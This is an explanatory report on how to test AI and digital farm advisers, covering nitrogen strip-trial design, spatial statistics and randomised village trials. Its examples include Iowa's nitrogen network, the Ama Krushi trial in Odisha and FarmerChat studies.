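Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture*, tested an AI adviser for winter wheat in England. A machine-learning model set the season's nitrogen total at sowing, and a language model then adjusted the doses as farmers reported problems. At one trial site in 2025–26, plots that followed the adviser received 220 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and yielded 6.28 tonnes, compared with 290 kilograms and 6.14 tonnes under the farm company's own programme. Taken alone, these results suggest that the adviser saved 70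 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare without reducing yield.

The team had also planted plots at seven rates from 0 to 300 kilograms, and the plots with 50 kilograms yielded about 6.35 tonnes. Both programmes therefore probably applied far more fertiliser than the yield required. Bread wheat also has to reach about 13% protein, and the seven-rate plots reached that at roughly 148 kilograms, about 70 less than the adviser's rate. The comparison is rough because those plots were fertilised on a simpler schedule, but without them nobody would have suspected that the adviser's rate was high.

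Measuring protein also changed the verdict on the previous season's version of the adviser. Yields at five sites didn't differ significantly from standard practice, but protein was lower at all five, and significantly so at four. (Only one of the sites reached 13% under either programme.)

### Why one field needs several rates

A trial of two rates can show which one earned more, but it can't identify the best rate, because many response curves fit the same two yields. The best rate could lie between the two or well above or below both. Ohio State University Extension has a simple protocol of this kind, which compares the regional recommendation with that rate plus 50 pounds. It can reasonably test whether the recommendation is too low, but it can't show that the recommendation is, for example, 40 pounds too high.

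A trial needs at least three rates to locate an optimum. The Nebraska On-Farm Research Network's *Grower N Rate +/- 50 lb/ac Rate Comparison* uses the farmer's own rate, 50 pounds less and 50 pounds more, for example 100, 150 and 200. On the example curve those rates yield 190, 212.5 and 220 bushels, and the only parabola through all three points correctly puts the most profitable rate at 178. But an average of four strips is commonly off by 3 bushels. The estimate rises to 196 if the middle rate's average is that much too low, and falls to 170 if it is that much too high.

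Testing more rates reduces the effect of such errors and lets the analyst check whether the curve has the right shape. Ohio State University Extension's *Corn Nitrogen Rate Trial Protocol* calls for at least five rates, spaced at least 40 pounds an acre apart. Even then, the optimum is uncertain. *Accurate prediction is not profitable advice* (2026), which uses British wheat trials with several rates, estimates the noise in the measured optimum at about 23 kilograms per hectare, or 20 pounds an acre. Even a perfect adviser would appear to miss the optimum by about that much, which is another reason to grade advice by profit.

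### Why neighbouring plots resemble each other

Soil, slope and drainage usually change gradually across a field, so yields at nearby spots tend to be similar. Statisticians call this *spatial autocorrelation*. In the simulated field that Cao and colleagues used, the correlation between yields at two spots d metres apart was e^(−d/300). The average yield was 2,500 kilograms per hectare, with a standard deviation of 500, which gives these figures:

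| Distance between spots | Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference in yield |
|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 0.90 | 218 kg/ha |
| 300 metres | 0.37 | 562 kg/ha |
| 900 metres | 0.05 | 689 kg/ha |

This similarity makes comparisons between neighbouring spots more precise, because the soil contributes only a third as much scatter at 30 metres as at 900. But it also means that neighbouring readings aren't separate evidence. On the same figures, 50 yield readings along a 500-metre strip estimate the field's average about as precisely as 1.6 readings from unrelated spots. This is why so many of the trials produced false positives when Cao and colleagues analysed them reading by reading.

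A side-by-side comparison can also mislead without any statistical error. Suppose yield rises by 2 bushels with each strip from west to east, and an experimenter alternates two equally good treatments, A and B, across eight strips. B is always just east of A, so it yields 2 bushels more in all four pairs, which looks like excellent evidence that B is better. Assigning treatments to all eight strips at random could be worse, since an unlucky draw could put every A in the west and give B an average lead of 8 bushels.

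Fisher's blocks limit the error a gradient causes. Each neighbouring pair is a block, and a coin toss decides which treatment goes where within it. The gradient then favours A in some pairs and B in others, so results vary between pairs and the calculated uncertainty reflects the gradient. The sample layout from Practical Farmers of Iowa (2023) is better still, because its order (typical, reduced, reduced, typical, reduced, typical, typical, reduced) cancels a steady gradient exactly.

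Real fields are patchier than that, so analysts also use spatial models. A spatial model estimates from the data how quickly similarity fades with distance, then uses neighbouring strips to predict how good each strip's ground is. It attributes to the treatment only what the ground doesn't explain. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, a trial with four replicates of 500-metre strips could usually detect a yield difference of 8.4% with a plain analysis and 4.9% with a spatial one. The plain analysis needed eight replicates to match that. For a 220-bushel maize crop, 4.9% is still about 11 bushels.

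### The size, number and order of strips

The width of a plot depends largely on the farm's machinery. It should match the width of the spreader and leave room for a full pass of the harvester. Li, Mieno and Bullock describe a 2020 experiment in DeKalb County, Illinois, with 287 plots on a field of about 59 hectares. Each plot was 24.4 metres wide, the same as the urea spreader, and 57 to 73 metres long.

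For a given area, many short strips are better than a few long ones. Cao and colleagues compared designs that gave each treatment the same total area, and the one with more replicates could detect a smaller difference in all 66 comparisons. For example, twelve strips of 200 metres could detect a yield difference of 2.4%, while three strips of 800 metres could detect one of 6.4%. If longer strips take no extra work, though, the farmer may as well use the full length of the field.

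Simulated trials partly support both Gosset, who favoured a fixed order of treatments, and Fisher, who favoured a random one. On long strips, a fixed repeating order gave slightly more precise estimates than a random order. But when two sets of strips laid end to end used the same fixed order, a plain analysis gave a false positive in 12.6% of trials, against 5.1% with random order. In that layout, a spatial analysis of the strip averages was reliable with the fixed order, but with random order it gave too many false positives unless there were at least eight replicates. The plain analysis is therefore safer for a small randomised trial of that kind. Farmers still often skip randomisation, according to *An empirical comparison of systematic and randomized field experimental designs* (2026).

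A fixed order makes more sense for mapping the best rate for each part of the field. In *Optimal design for on-farm strip trials*, Cao, Grose and colleagues (2022) found that fixed layouts were better for this purpose when yield follows a curve. Li, Mieno and Bullock simulated a 37-hectare maize field 1,000 times and tried 13 layouts of six nitrogen rates. For each layout, they used the trial's results to write a nitrogen plan for the field, then calculated the plan's true profit.

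In simulated nitrogen trials, grouping the strips into blocks raised profit by about $3.50 to $4 a hectare. The best layout was a Latin square, in which each rate appears once in every row and column of a block, with a limit on how abruptly the rate could change. Plain strips in a well-chosen fixed order came within $1 a hectare of that layout's profit, and they don't need a spreader that can change its rate within a strip. The worst layouts earned up to $26 a hectare less because they raised the rate gradually across the field, where soil also changes gradually, making the two effects impossible to separate. The simulations covered one shape of response on a fairly uniform Illinois field and left out changes in weather between years.

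An overseer deciding whether to accept an adviser needs a reliable test more than a good map of the field, so the strips should be randomly ordered within each block.

### Buffer zones and yield data

Grain takes several seconds to travel from the front of the harvester to the sensor, so when the machine crosses from one rate to another, the monitor records a blend of the two yields. Li, Mieno and Bullock assumed that readings need 12 metres to settle and discarded that stretch of every plot, a sixth of the field in total. Spreaders also scatter some fertiliser across the boundary between strips, so it's safer to harvest the middle of each strip separately.

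The remaining data need cleaning. Gong, Mieno and Bullock (2022), in *Using On-farm Precision Experimentation Data to Analyse Maximum Return to Nitrogen (MRTN) Recommendations*, removed extreme yields and rates, data from the ends of the field where machines turn, and readings that mixed two treatments. They averaged the rest within subplots about 12 metres long.

Removing extreme yields is risky if a trial includes plots without nitrogen. In a field that averages 220 bushels, a reading of 100 may be the true yield of unfertilised maize, even though it looks like a sensor fault. If so, deleting it would make nitrogen look less valuable than it is. The analyst should set the cleaning rules before seeing which treatment each reading belongs to, and judge extremes within each nitrogen rate. The yield monitor also needs to measure low yields accurately, and Purdue University recommends calibrating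 it across the whole range of nitrogen rates.

If cleaning leaves gaps in the strips, simple averages become less reliable, because one strip may have lost readings from its best ground and another from its worst. When 10 to 40% of each strip was missing, Cao and colleagues could detect differences half as large with a spatial model of the individual readings as with simple averages. The model needs a term that identifies which readings came from the same strip.

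### The Iowa Nitrogen Initiative

Iowa has the largest network of nitrogen trials on working farms. Iowa State University runs it, the state pays for most of it, and farm organisations contribute. In its first year, 2022, it ran 150 trials, more than half of them on the university's own research farms, according to Iowa State University's *2023 Iowa Nitrogen Initiative Trials* (2022). By 2025 it was designing 620 trials a year with 141 farmers, according to Iowa Corn's *Iowa Nitrogen Initiative Year in Review for 2025* (2026).

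Each trial occupies 2 to 5 acres of an ordinary field. The researchers use earlier yield maps to choose the spot, then randomly assign each rate to at least five plots. The farmer's equipment applies the rates automatically, and the farmer treats the rest of the field as usual. Plots without nitrogen show how much the soil supplies by itself. Farmers who include them get $600 for the lost yield, but only 32 of the 620 trials in 2025 had them.

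The Iowa Nitrogen Initiative estimates that using farmers' variable-rate equipment cuts the cost of a trial by 90% compared with a research farm. It also reports over 1,400 trials and $2.1 million from partners over four years, or 54 cents for every dollar from the state. This implies total funding of about $6 million, or roughly $4,300 per trial, though that also covers the initiative's other work. The Minnesota Department of Agriculture pays the farmer $1,500 and the crop adviser $700 for each trial in its own programme.

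The network needs this many sites because one field's optimal nitrogen rate is a poor guide to another's. The Manure Scoop's *What do Iowa Nitrogen Innovative on-farm trials say about optimal N rate* (2026) analysed nearly 500 of the trials from 2023 and 2024. Region, year and yield together explained only 26% of the variation in the optimal rate, and whether the previous crop was maize or soybeans made no significant difference. Some of the remaining variation is measurement noise, and an AI adviser would have to predict the rest to be worth paying for.

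The number of trials somewhat overstates the evidence, because there were more than four trials per farmer in 2025 and trials on one farm share a manager and much of the same weather. The university's average optimum for that year came from 420 trials, about 200 fewer than the initiative had designed. Some of the missing results may have arrived late, but if flooded or badly managed trials are more likely to drop out, the average reflects better conditions than farmers usually face.

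Farmers act on trial results. Baxter's *New tool helps find Goldilocks nitrogen level* describes Andy Petersen of Jones County, who changed his nitrogen plan after a trial showed that his field's optimum could be higher. But one season's results are weak grounds for changing a rate. A farmer who raised his rate because of a 2024 trial, when optimum rates across Iowa were unusually high, would have faced an unusually low optimum in 2025.

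Iowa State University's *Iowa Nitrogen Initiative* explains that the trials also supply data for N-FACT, an online tool that recommends nitrogen rates by combining trial results with the crop simulator APSIM. The initiative estimates that Iowa's farmers could save $432 million a year by following N-FACT instead of the older regional recommendation. Spread over the state's roughly 13 million acres of maize, that is about $33 an acre. On the example curve, missing the optimum by nearly 50 pounds would cost the same amount. The estimate comes from an economic analysis of the rate trials. A more convincing test would apply N-FACT's rate to some strips and the regional rate to others over several seasons.

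### Forty-two experiments in Illinois and Ohio

The regional recommendation did well when Ransom and colleagues replayed it on past trials, but Gong and colleagues judged it less favorably after using 42 large experiments that 12 farms in Illinois and Ohio ran between 2016 and 2021. In 38 of these, the range of tested rates included the regional recommendation, so the team could compare it with the rate that would have earned the most.

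By the team's count, the optimum fell outside the regional calculator's profitable range in 31 of the 38 experiments. The recommendation was too low in 23 and too high in eight. Two fields a mile apart on one Ohio farm got the same recommendation of 192 pounds in 2021, but their measured optima were 151 and 210. The 151 is at the edge of the range the team could evaluate, so that field's true optimum may be lower.

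Part of this mismatch is probably noise. The calculator's range extends only about 16 pounds either side of its recommendation. If measured optima in maize are as noisy as those in wheat, about two in five would fall outside that range even if the recommendation were perfect. Noise alone can't easily explain why 31 of 38 fell outside it, or why so many of them missed in the same direction. But the data come from only 12 farms, so the direction may differ elsewhere, and in Ransom and colleagues' trials the regional rates were too high on average.

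The paper also reports that farmers' own rates often beat the recommendation. That result is less reliable, because the paper's tables list one farm's usual rates as 757 and 863 pounds an acre, which must be errors.

The study shows that a single rate suits many fields badly, and an AI company could quote it as proof that farmers need better advice than a regional average. But Gong and colleagues found each optimal rate after the harvest, and an adviser has to find it in spring.

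### What a farm with four replicates can conclude

Twenty-four farmers ran 27 strip trials in 2025, nearly all with four replicates, to compare their typical nitrogen rate with a lower one. They cut the rate by 43 pounds on average. Practical Farmers of Iowa's *Can We Reduce N Rates to Corn and Improve ROI?* (2026) reports that, under all three sets of prices considered, the cut saved money in 11 trials and lost money in eight. In the other eight, whether the cut saved money depended on prices.

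Four replicates are enough to detect large effects. Ten farmers also left some strips without nitrogen, and nine of them measured significant losses in maize yield, of between 34 and 116 bushels an acre.

The results of small cuts can be harder to interpret. Chris Von Holten, in Illinois, reduced his fertiliser rate by 20 pounds an acre and harvested 11 fewer bushels an acre, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. At the middle prices, he saved $16 an acre on fertiliser but harvested $48 less maize, so the results table shows a loss of $32. Yet the page about his farm describes the trial as a likely saving, and he concluded that he could probably lower his rate.

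The contradiction arises because the report's analysts treat a yield difference as zero when it isn't significant, so the saved fertiliser counts entirely as profit. This rule favours noisy trials, since the more the strips vary, the larger a loss must be to count. It probably explains why the number of trials that saved money at every price, eleven, matches the number with no significant yield loss.

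A loss that isn't statistically significant can still be large. If the 95% interval around Von Holten's 11-bushel loss is symmetrical and includes zero, it also includes a loss of 22 bushels. At the middle prices, the cut could therefore have gained him $16 an acre or cost him $80. It is more useful to compare the interval with the break-even loss, which is the $16 saving divided by the price of maize, or 3.7 bushels. He could conclude that the cut pays only if every loss in the interval were smaller than that. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and few trials with four replicates could pass one for a cut of 20 pounds.

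The English wheat trial has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals were wide and that they didn't formally test for equivalence. Working back from their figures, the adviser's yield in the 2025–26 example could have been anywhere from about 1.2 tonnes a hectare below standard practice to 1.5 tonnes above it. The 70 kilograms of nitrogen it saved would be worth about 0.35 tonnes of wheat if a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kilograms of grain.

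Statistically significant results from small trials can mislead too, because only large measured differences reach significance in them. Scott Lightly, in Minnesota, lost 33 bushels after cutting 27 pounds of nitrogen. That loss per pound is larger than the gain from even the first pound of nitrogen on the example curve. The loss is probably real, but chance may well have exaggerated it.

Pooling 27 trials with four replicates each gives 108 pairs of strips, which would be enough to detect a loss of about $12 an acre if every farm had tested the same cut and weather had no effect. Because weather does have an effect, the farmers also need more seasons. One of them, Don Putz, had finished his second year and wanted at least five before drawing a conclusion.

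### Who volunteers, and what trials leave out

Farmers who choose to host trials are seldom typical. Practical Farmers of Iowa tested whether farmers who had invested in soil health for years could use less nitrogen, and most of its volunteers grow cover crops and rarely plough. Their typical rate in 2025 averaged 171 pounds, the same as Iowa's average optimum that year, while the average Iowa field in Baum and Archontoulis's study got about 39 pounds more than its optimum. A cut of 43 pounds would therefore have suited many ordinary farms better than it suited these volunteers. Relying on volunteers probably made the advice look worse here, although people usually worry that it makes advice look too good.

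Other programmes select farms through their entry requirements. The Iowa network requires variable-rate equipment and a calibrated yield monitor, which rules out many smaller farms. Minnesota's advanced trials exclude fields that had manure or alfalfa in the past five years and call for consistent soil. These restrictions reduce variation between fields, but an adviser that does well in the trials could still fail on a dairy farm, where manure and alfalfa are common. An overseer can check for this by comparing the trial farms' usual nitrogen rates, sizes and soils with those of the adviser's users.

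Fields in trials also get better management than ordinary ones. In the English study, the team logged every reason for changing the adviser's plan during the 2025–26 season. Four of the 11 reasons on two commercial farms concerned cost, but none of the seven at the two trial sites did, possibly because a trial's budget is fixed before the season starts. A farmer short of money may skip the last dose, so a trial in which every dose is funded can't show what the advice is worth to him.

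Some effects also outlast the trial. Iowa State University Extension notes that leftover nitrogen reduces the next crop's need for fertiliser. A low rate can therefore look good for a season while the crop uses up what earlier years left behind. Wang and colleagues moved their trials to different fields each year, so they couldn't have detected this. A simple way to check is to fertilise the whole field evenly the following season and harvest the old strips separately. If the strips that got less nitrogen now yield less, part of the first year's saving came from using up nitrogen already in the soil.

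To observe slower effects, farmers have to keep the strips in place for longer. Iowa Corn reports that Mark Mueller, an Iowa farmer, has kept strips with and without cover crops in one field since 2016. The programme that set them up ended in 2021, but he carried on because he still learns something from them every year.

### Questions to ask of a trial report

- What was the alternative? A win over a farmer who applies far too much is weak evidence. Look for a range of rates on both sides of the advice.
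- Who decided which strip got which rate, and did they draw lots within blocks?
- How many strips, farms and seasons were there? Ignore the number of yield readings.
- How many trials did the organisers start, and what happened to the ones missing from the results?
- When did they set the rules for cleaning the yield data?
- Does the report give the difference in money, with an interval? "No significant difference" is good news only if the interval rules out a loss bigger than the saving.
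- What did the trial farms normally apply, and how does that compare with the farms that will use the advice?
- Did anyone harvest the same strips separately the next year?

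## Comparing farms with and without the AI adviser

To find out whether having an AI adviser helps, an overseer has to compare whole farms that have access to it with whole farms that don't. Strip trials, which can test a fertiliser rate, won't work here because a farmer may ask the adviser about seed in April, caterpillars in June and prices in October, and she can't forget its answers when she moves from one strip to the next.

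### Why users and non-users make a poor comparison

Users are the easiest people to survey, but even an accurate survey of them can't show how they would have farmed without the app. When 60 Decibels surveyed FarmerChat users in Kenya, 99% said its recommendations were trustworthy, but farmers who distrust an app mostly stop using it.

Adding non-users to the survey helps less than one might expect. *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024) reports a trial in 257 villages in Kenya and the Indian state of Haryana. In half the villages, agronomists looked at smartphone pictures of farmers' crops and sent each farmer personal advice. In the other half, farmers got generic messages timed to the crop's growth. Personalising the advice had no detectable effect on farmers' knowledge, yields or crop damage. Yet in both groups, farmers who said they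 had received and read the messages knew more than similar farmers who hadn't.

Farmers who read their messages did better than those who didn't, whether the advice was personal or generic. An overseer who had surveyed only the villages with personal advice might have credited the pictures for the difference. Perhaps any message helps, or perhaps readers were keener farmers to begin with. The team matched readers with non-readers who had similar recorded characteristics, but that can't rule out unrecorded differences such as keenness.

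Confounding can also make advice look harmful. In India, farmers who received more messages reported lower yields and more crop damage, whether the messages were personal or generic. This may be because farmers with failing crops have more reason to stay in touch with an advisory service, and it's unlikely that the messages caused the damage. The problem should be worse for chatbots, because farmers decide when to ask, and those with more pests will probably ask about them more often.

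### Drawing lots by farmer or by village

If a lottery decides who is offered the adviser, keen farmers and farmers with pest problems should be split about equally between the two groups. The overseer then compares everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't, including people who ignored the offer, because leaving them out would bring the confounding back. Ceballos and colleagues also report results for only the farmers who received at least one message. Those results are less reliable because farmers offered personal advice were 5 percentage points less likely to have received any message, so the two sets of recipients may have differed from the start.

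Randomly assigning individual farmers gives the most precise comparison, but those who get the advice may share it with neighbours in the comparison group. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reviewed 41 such evaluations and noted that farmers' social networks help new methods spread. The more farmers share the advice, the more the trial will understate the service's benefit. If a service raises its users' yields by 4%, and neighbours in the comparison group get a quarter of that benefit, the trial will show a gain of 3%.

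Drawing lots village by village prevents most of this leakage, but it makes the trial less precise. Farmers in one village share soil, weather and shops, so a second farmer from the same village adds less information than a farmer from somewhere else. The usual correction is

effective number of farmers = actual number ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of farmers surveyed per village and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between villages. If ρ is 0.1, then 3,000 farmers spread over 600 villages are worth about 2,140 independent ones. The same 3,000 farmers in 60 villages are worth only about 510.

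Ceballos and colleagues used this in Kenya. After increasing the number of villages from 60 to 157, they calculated that they could interview 8 farmers per village at the end instead of 12. With ρ at 0.1, the extra four farmers per village would have added 50% more interviews but only about 21% more information.

### When only some farmers use the adviser

Many farmers who are offered an adviser never use it, which dilutes the result:

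effect of access = effect of use × share who use it

In the Haryana villages, about 10% of invited farmers enrolled in the first season and 27% in the last. In Kenya, 70 to 80% enrolled for maize, largely because one trained farmer in each village signed up neighbours and photographed their fields. If using the service raised yields by 5%, offering it would raise average yields by 0.5% at 10% enrolment, 1.35% at 27%, and 3.75% at 75%.

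When dilution shrinks the measured effect, the number of farmers a trial needs rises with the square of the shrinkage. A trial with 10% enrolment needs 100 times as many farmers as one with full enrolment, and a trial with 75% enrolment needs 1.8 times as many. Money spent on signing farmers up can therefore improve a trial more than money spent on interviews.

Farmers in the comparison group may be able to get the adviser too, since anyone with a smartphone can download a free chatbot. The share in the formula then becomes the difference in use between the two groups. If 60% of farmers use it in the villages that were offered it and 20% use it elsewhere, the difference is 40 percentage points, and a 5% effect of use appears as a 2% difference between the groups.

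An overseer can also estimate the effect of using the adviser by dividing the effect of access by the share of farmers offered it who use it. This works only if the offer changes nothing for farmers who don't use the adviser, so it fails if they get the advice from a neighbour. Dividing also magnifies the uncertainty. If 10% of farmers use the adviser, a gain of 0.5%, give or take 1%, becomes a gain of 5%, give or take 10%. A ministry deciding whether to fund the service needs the effect of access, while a farmer deciding whether to use it cares about the effect of use.

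### The Odisha trial

The best-measured precedent is a trial of Ama Krushi, a free telephone service for farmers in the Indian state of Odisha. Its advice came from agronomists, not generative AI. The non-profit Precision Development ran the service with the state government. It sent farmers recorded advice every week, and local agronomists answered questions that farmers left on a hotline. If many farmers in an area reported the same pest, the service sent a message about it to everyone nearby.

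In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 13,675 rice farmers in five districts that the state had left out of the early rollout. They offered the service to half of the farmers, chosen individually by lottery. The first 5,204 farmers joined for the 2021 rainy season and the other 8,471 for the 2022 season. To limit the spread of advice to farmers without the service, the organisers gave access to at most 15% of farming households in each panchayat, a local unit covering several villages, according to Precision Development's *Customized Digital Advice Can Help Farmers Reduce Crop Loss* (2025). Most users still said they had shared advice with neighbours and friends.

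In the first season, 94% of the farmers offered the service listened to at least some farming advice, so non-users diluted the result very little. But farmers listened for an average of just 28 minutes over the whole season, and only 4% submitted a question. This limits what we can learn from the trial about chatbots, which mostly give advice only when farmers ask.

The follow-up surveys covered only the first 5,204 farmers, and about 3,800 of them reported their harvests each year. Over the two seasons, farmers with access averaged yields 1.74% higher and harvests 4.12% larger than farmers without it. Harvest rose more than yield partly because farmers with access planted about 1.8% more land, although that difference could be chance. Among farmers whose yields had been below the local median before the trial, extra land accounted for about 60% of the increase in harvest, which measuring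 only yield per hectare would have missed.

The evidence is stronger for the harvest result than for the yield result. After Cole and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes at once, the chance of seeing a difference that large if the service had no effect was about 1% for harvest and about 18% for yield. By the rule of 2.8 standard errors, two seasons of surveys would usually detect a yield effect of about 2.9% or more, but could not reliably detect a true gain of 1.74%.

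Most of the benefit seems to have come in areas with very heavy rain or too little rain. In 2021, more than 250 millimetres of rain fell within two days in areas where about 30% of the farmers lived. In those areas, farmers with the service harvested 9.4% more than farmers without it. Elsewhere the difference was about 1%. In 2022, in areas with too little rain, the service reduced the share of farmers who lost over half their crop by 5.8 percentage points, or about a fifth. The service made no difference in the areas where the Mahanandi river burst its banks that August. The agronomists had no warning to pass on, and perhaps farmers could have done little with one.

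This pattern makes sense, since advice on draining a field is most valuable when the field is under water. But one September downpour isn't much evidence about downpours in general. Cole and colleagues also identified the weather events afterwards, and once they corrected for the number of comparisons, the difference between the rain-soaked areas and the rest could have been due to chance.

If the pattern is real, the value of the service depends heavily on the year. Excess rain affected 21% of Odisha's farmers in 2021, compared with 6% in an average year. Cole and colleagues calculated that the service returned about $10 for every dollar spent in 2021, counting only the gains in rain-soaked areas. With an average year's rain, the same calculation gives about $3. (The long-run figure returns to about $10, but mainly because the service later reached many more farmers for the same budget.)

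### Why the trial could not settle profit

Profit is much harder to measure than harvest because it is a small difference between two large amounts. The farmers without access grew rice worth about 32,800 rupees and spent about 25,600 growing it, so a modest error in either number can cause a large error in profit. Cole and colleagues collected cost data only in the first year, from 1,929 farmers. They estimated that access raised profit by 326 rupees, or 4.2%, with a 95% interval from a decrease of 1,493 rupees to an increase of 2,146.

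Based on that interval, the smallest difference the trial could detect is about 2,600 rupees, a third of the average profit. Before the trial, the team had estimated that measuring profit precisely would take a sample about ten times larger. Even with ten times the 1,929 farmers, the smallest detectable effect would be about 11% of average profit. Detecting a gain of 326 rupees would take about 120,000 farmers.

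The result also depends on how unsold rice is valued. Farmers sold only 35% of their harvest and presumably ate or stored most of the rest. Cole and colleagues valued it at 14 rupees a kilogram, the typical price farmers received, and then at 29 rupees, the price in shops. Using the average effect on profit, the return per dollar spent is about $6 at the lower price and about $19 at the higher one. The intervals around both estimates include large losses. Precision Development's *Impact Evaluation of Ama Krushi* reports a return of $12 to $19 per dollar without an interval, which makes the evidence on profit look much firmer than it is.

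Two of the paper's four authors work for Precision Development and a third sits on its board. However, they registered their analysis plan before the first follow-up survey, and they openly acknowledge that the profit result is weak.

### Two seasons from the satellite

Farmers reported their own yields and harvests, and about a fifth of them dropped out of each survey. As a check, Cole and colleagues walked the boundary of each farmer's main rice plot with a GPS device and estimated its yield from satellite images. They trained the estimates on 1,247 small patches of rice they had cut and weighed. The estimates were typically off by 1,194 kilograms per hectare, on an average yield of 3,227.

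The satellite images were most useful for checking whether dropouts had skewed the survey results. Farmers who answered the surveys had about the same satellite-estimated yields as those who didn't, both with and without the service. So the survey results probably don't come from successful users staying in the trial while disappointed ones left.

Satellite estimates of the service's effect on yields were mixed. In 2021, plots whose farmers had access yielded about 14 kilograms per hectare (0.5%) more than plots whose farmers did not. In 2022, across all 13,667 plots with data, they yielded 8 kilograms per hectare less, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Satellite estimates tend to shrink real differences, which could explain why the 2021 gain was so small, but not why the 2022 estimate was negative.

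Cole and colleagues suggest that farmers had changed how much of the plot they planted since the team measured the boundaries in early 2021. Suppose a farmer grew 480 kilograms of rice on a plot of 0.16 hectares that year, a yield of 3,000 kilograms per hectare. The next year she planted only 0.12 hectares and harvested 384 kilograms, so her yield rose to 3,200. Anyone still using the old boundary would divide 384 by 0.16 and conclude that her yield had fallen to 2,400. Satellite estimates that use the old boundary have the same problem, because they average her rice with whatever is growing on the rest of the plot.

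The surveys partly support this explanation. When the team divided farmers' reported 2022 harvests by the area the farmers said they had planted, access appeared to raise yields on the main plot by 1.9%. When they divided the same harvests by the old GPS area, the effect was −0.2%, close to the satellite estimate. But all these estimates are imprecise, and the service may simply have done little for these plots that year. The main plot was also less than 15% of a typical farmer's rice land, so the satellite estimate would not include any gain on the rest.

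Overall, the trial gives fairly good evidence that access to the service increased harvests by a few per cent, and weak evidence about profit. A gain of that size would be typical, since a review of seven digital farm-advice programmes, cited by Cole and colleagues, found an average yield gain of 4%. The World Bank reported a 1.6-fold yield increase for Virtual Agronomist, without giving a baseline. That 60% gain is 15 times the average in the review.

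### Trials of generative advisers

Economists are now testing chatbots in the same way. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a trial of FarmerChat in Kenya, and *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes another in Ethiopia. Economists use the registry, run by the American Economic Association, to publish a trial's design before its results. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes an ongoing trial of a fertiliser chatbot in northern Nigeria. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a smaller pilot in Kenya.

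| Place | Units in the draw | Farms | What differs between groups | Scheduled end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakuru, Kenya | 600 villages | 3,000 | FarmerChat or not, and a motivational video or not | March 2027 |
| Oromia, Ethiopia | 317 villages | About 2,600 | No introduction to FarmerChat, training for extension agents, or training plus encouragement to sign up farmers | January 2028 |
| Northern Nigeria | 240 villages | 1,680 | How the chatbot presents risk, and how farmers learn to ask about it | December 2027 |
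| Kenya (pilot) | Local traders who supply and advise farmers | Not stated | A WhatsApp chatbot or business as usual | January 2027 |

None of these trials has published results. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports preliminary observations from tests of FarmerChat in India and Kenya, including that farmers engage most with advice that fits their crop's growth stage and the local weather. This is evidence about usability and doesn't yet show whether the advice affects harvests.

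The Kenyan trial assigns 150 villages each to FarmerChat, the video, both, or neither, so the effects of FarmerChat and the video can each be tested by comparing 300 villages with 300. Its main outcomes are use of advisory services, knowledge, farming practices and farmers' sense of control over decisions, while yield and income are secondary. If Kenyan yields vary as much as Odisha's and ρ is 0.1, the trial should usually detect a change in yield of about 4% from access to FarmerChat over its two seasons. If only half the farmers with access use the app, it would have to raise users' yields by about 8% to produce that effect, which is twice the average for earlier digital services. Low use is a real possibility, since a survey by IFPRI, a food policy research institute, found that more households in Nakuru and a neighbouring county owned phones than used them for farming.

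The Ethiopian researchers report that the smallest effect on farm revenue their trial of FarmerChat can detect is about 21%. Detecting a 4% increase would require a trial about 28 times as large. The trial is better suited to showing whether farmers change what they do, although its figures for fertiliser adoption are puzzling. The registry entry equates 0.17 standard deviations with 3.5 percentage points, but for a yes-or-no outcome averaging 45%, 0.17 standard deviations would be about 8.5 points.

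Everyone in the Nigerian trial gets a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is better than having none. In one group, the chatbot recommends fertiliser and gives a single estimate of what the fertiliser will earn. In the other groups, it also gives a range of outcomes for different weather and prices. Some farmers in those groups watch a short video about risk, and others play an investment game with real payouts that nudges them to ask the chatbot about their odds. With 420 households in each group and the same assumptions as for Kenya, one season of data could reveal a yield difference between any two groups only if it were about 12% or more. A change in how much fertiliser farmers buy should be easier to detect.

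Weather could distort all of these results. El Niño years like this one tend to bring heavy rain to Kenya late in the year and drought to much of Ethiopia. If chatbots resemble Ama Krushi, they may help more than usual in such a season, or not at all if the problem is flooding.

### When the model changes before the trial ends

Farmers in the Kenyan trial started getting FarmerChat in November 2025 and will use it until the end of 2026. In early 2026 the service ran on models such as GPT-4o Mini, according to Digital Green, which has since launched FarmerChat 2.0. The trial's registry entry doesn't specify a version, so when the results come out it may be hard to tell which software they apply to.

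Comparing the seasons before and after an update is not a reliable way to judge whether the update helped. In Odisha, access to Ama Krushi raised harvests by 3.2% in 2021 and 4.9% in 2022. The difference between the two effects is well within what chance could produce, and farmers spent about 40% less time listening in the second year. There was no new model, but if the service had run on a language model that was updated between the two seasons, its developers could have claimed that the new version was about 50% better.

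One solution is to freeze the version, so that farmers in the trial keep the same model, instructions and reference documents until the last harvest, while the weather and price data continue to update. The result applies to a single known version, but nobody else will be using that version by then. A freeze can also be impossible to maintain, because a company that rents its model from a supplier loses access when the supplier retires the model. If the frozen version recommends a dangerous pesticide dose, the overseer has to correct it, so the trial's plan should allow safety fixes and require a record of each one.

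Another approach is to randomise between versions. When an update arrives, half of the villages with the adviser get it and the other half keep the old version for the season. Both halves have the same weather, so the comparison is fair. But detecting a small difference between versions takes many villages. If a trial of 600 villages can detect a 4% difference between having the adviser and not having it, a trial would need over 9,000 to detect a 1% difference between two versions.

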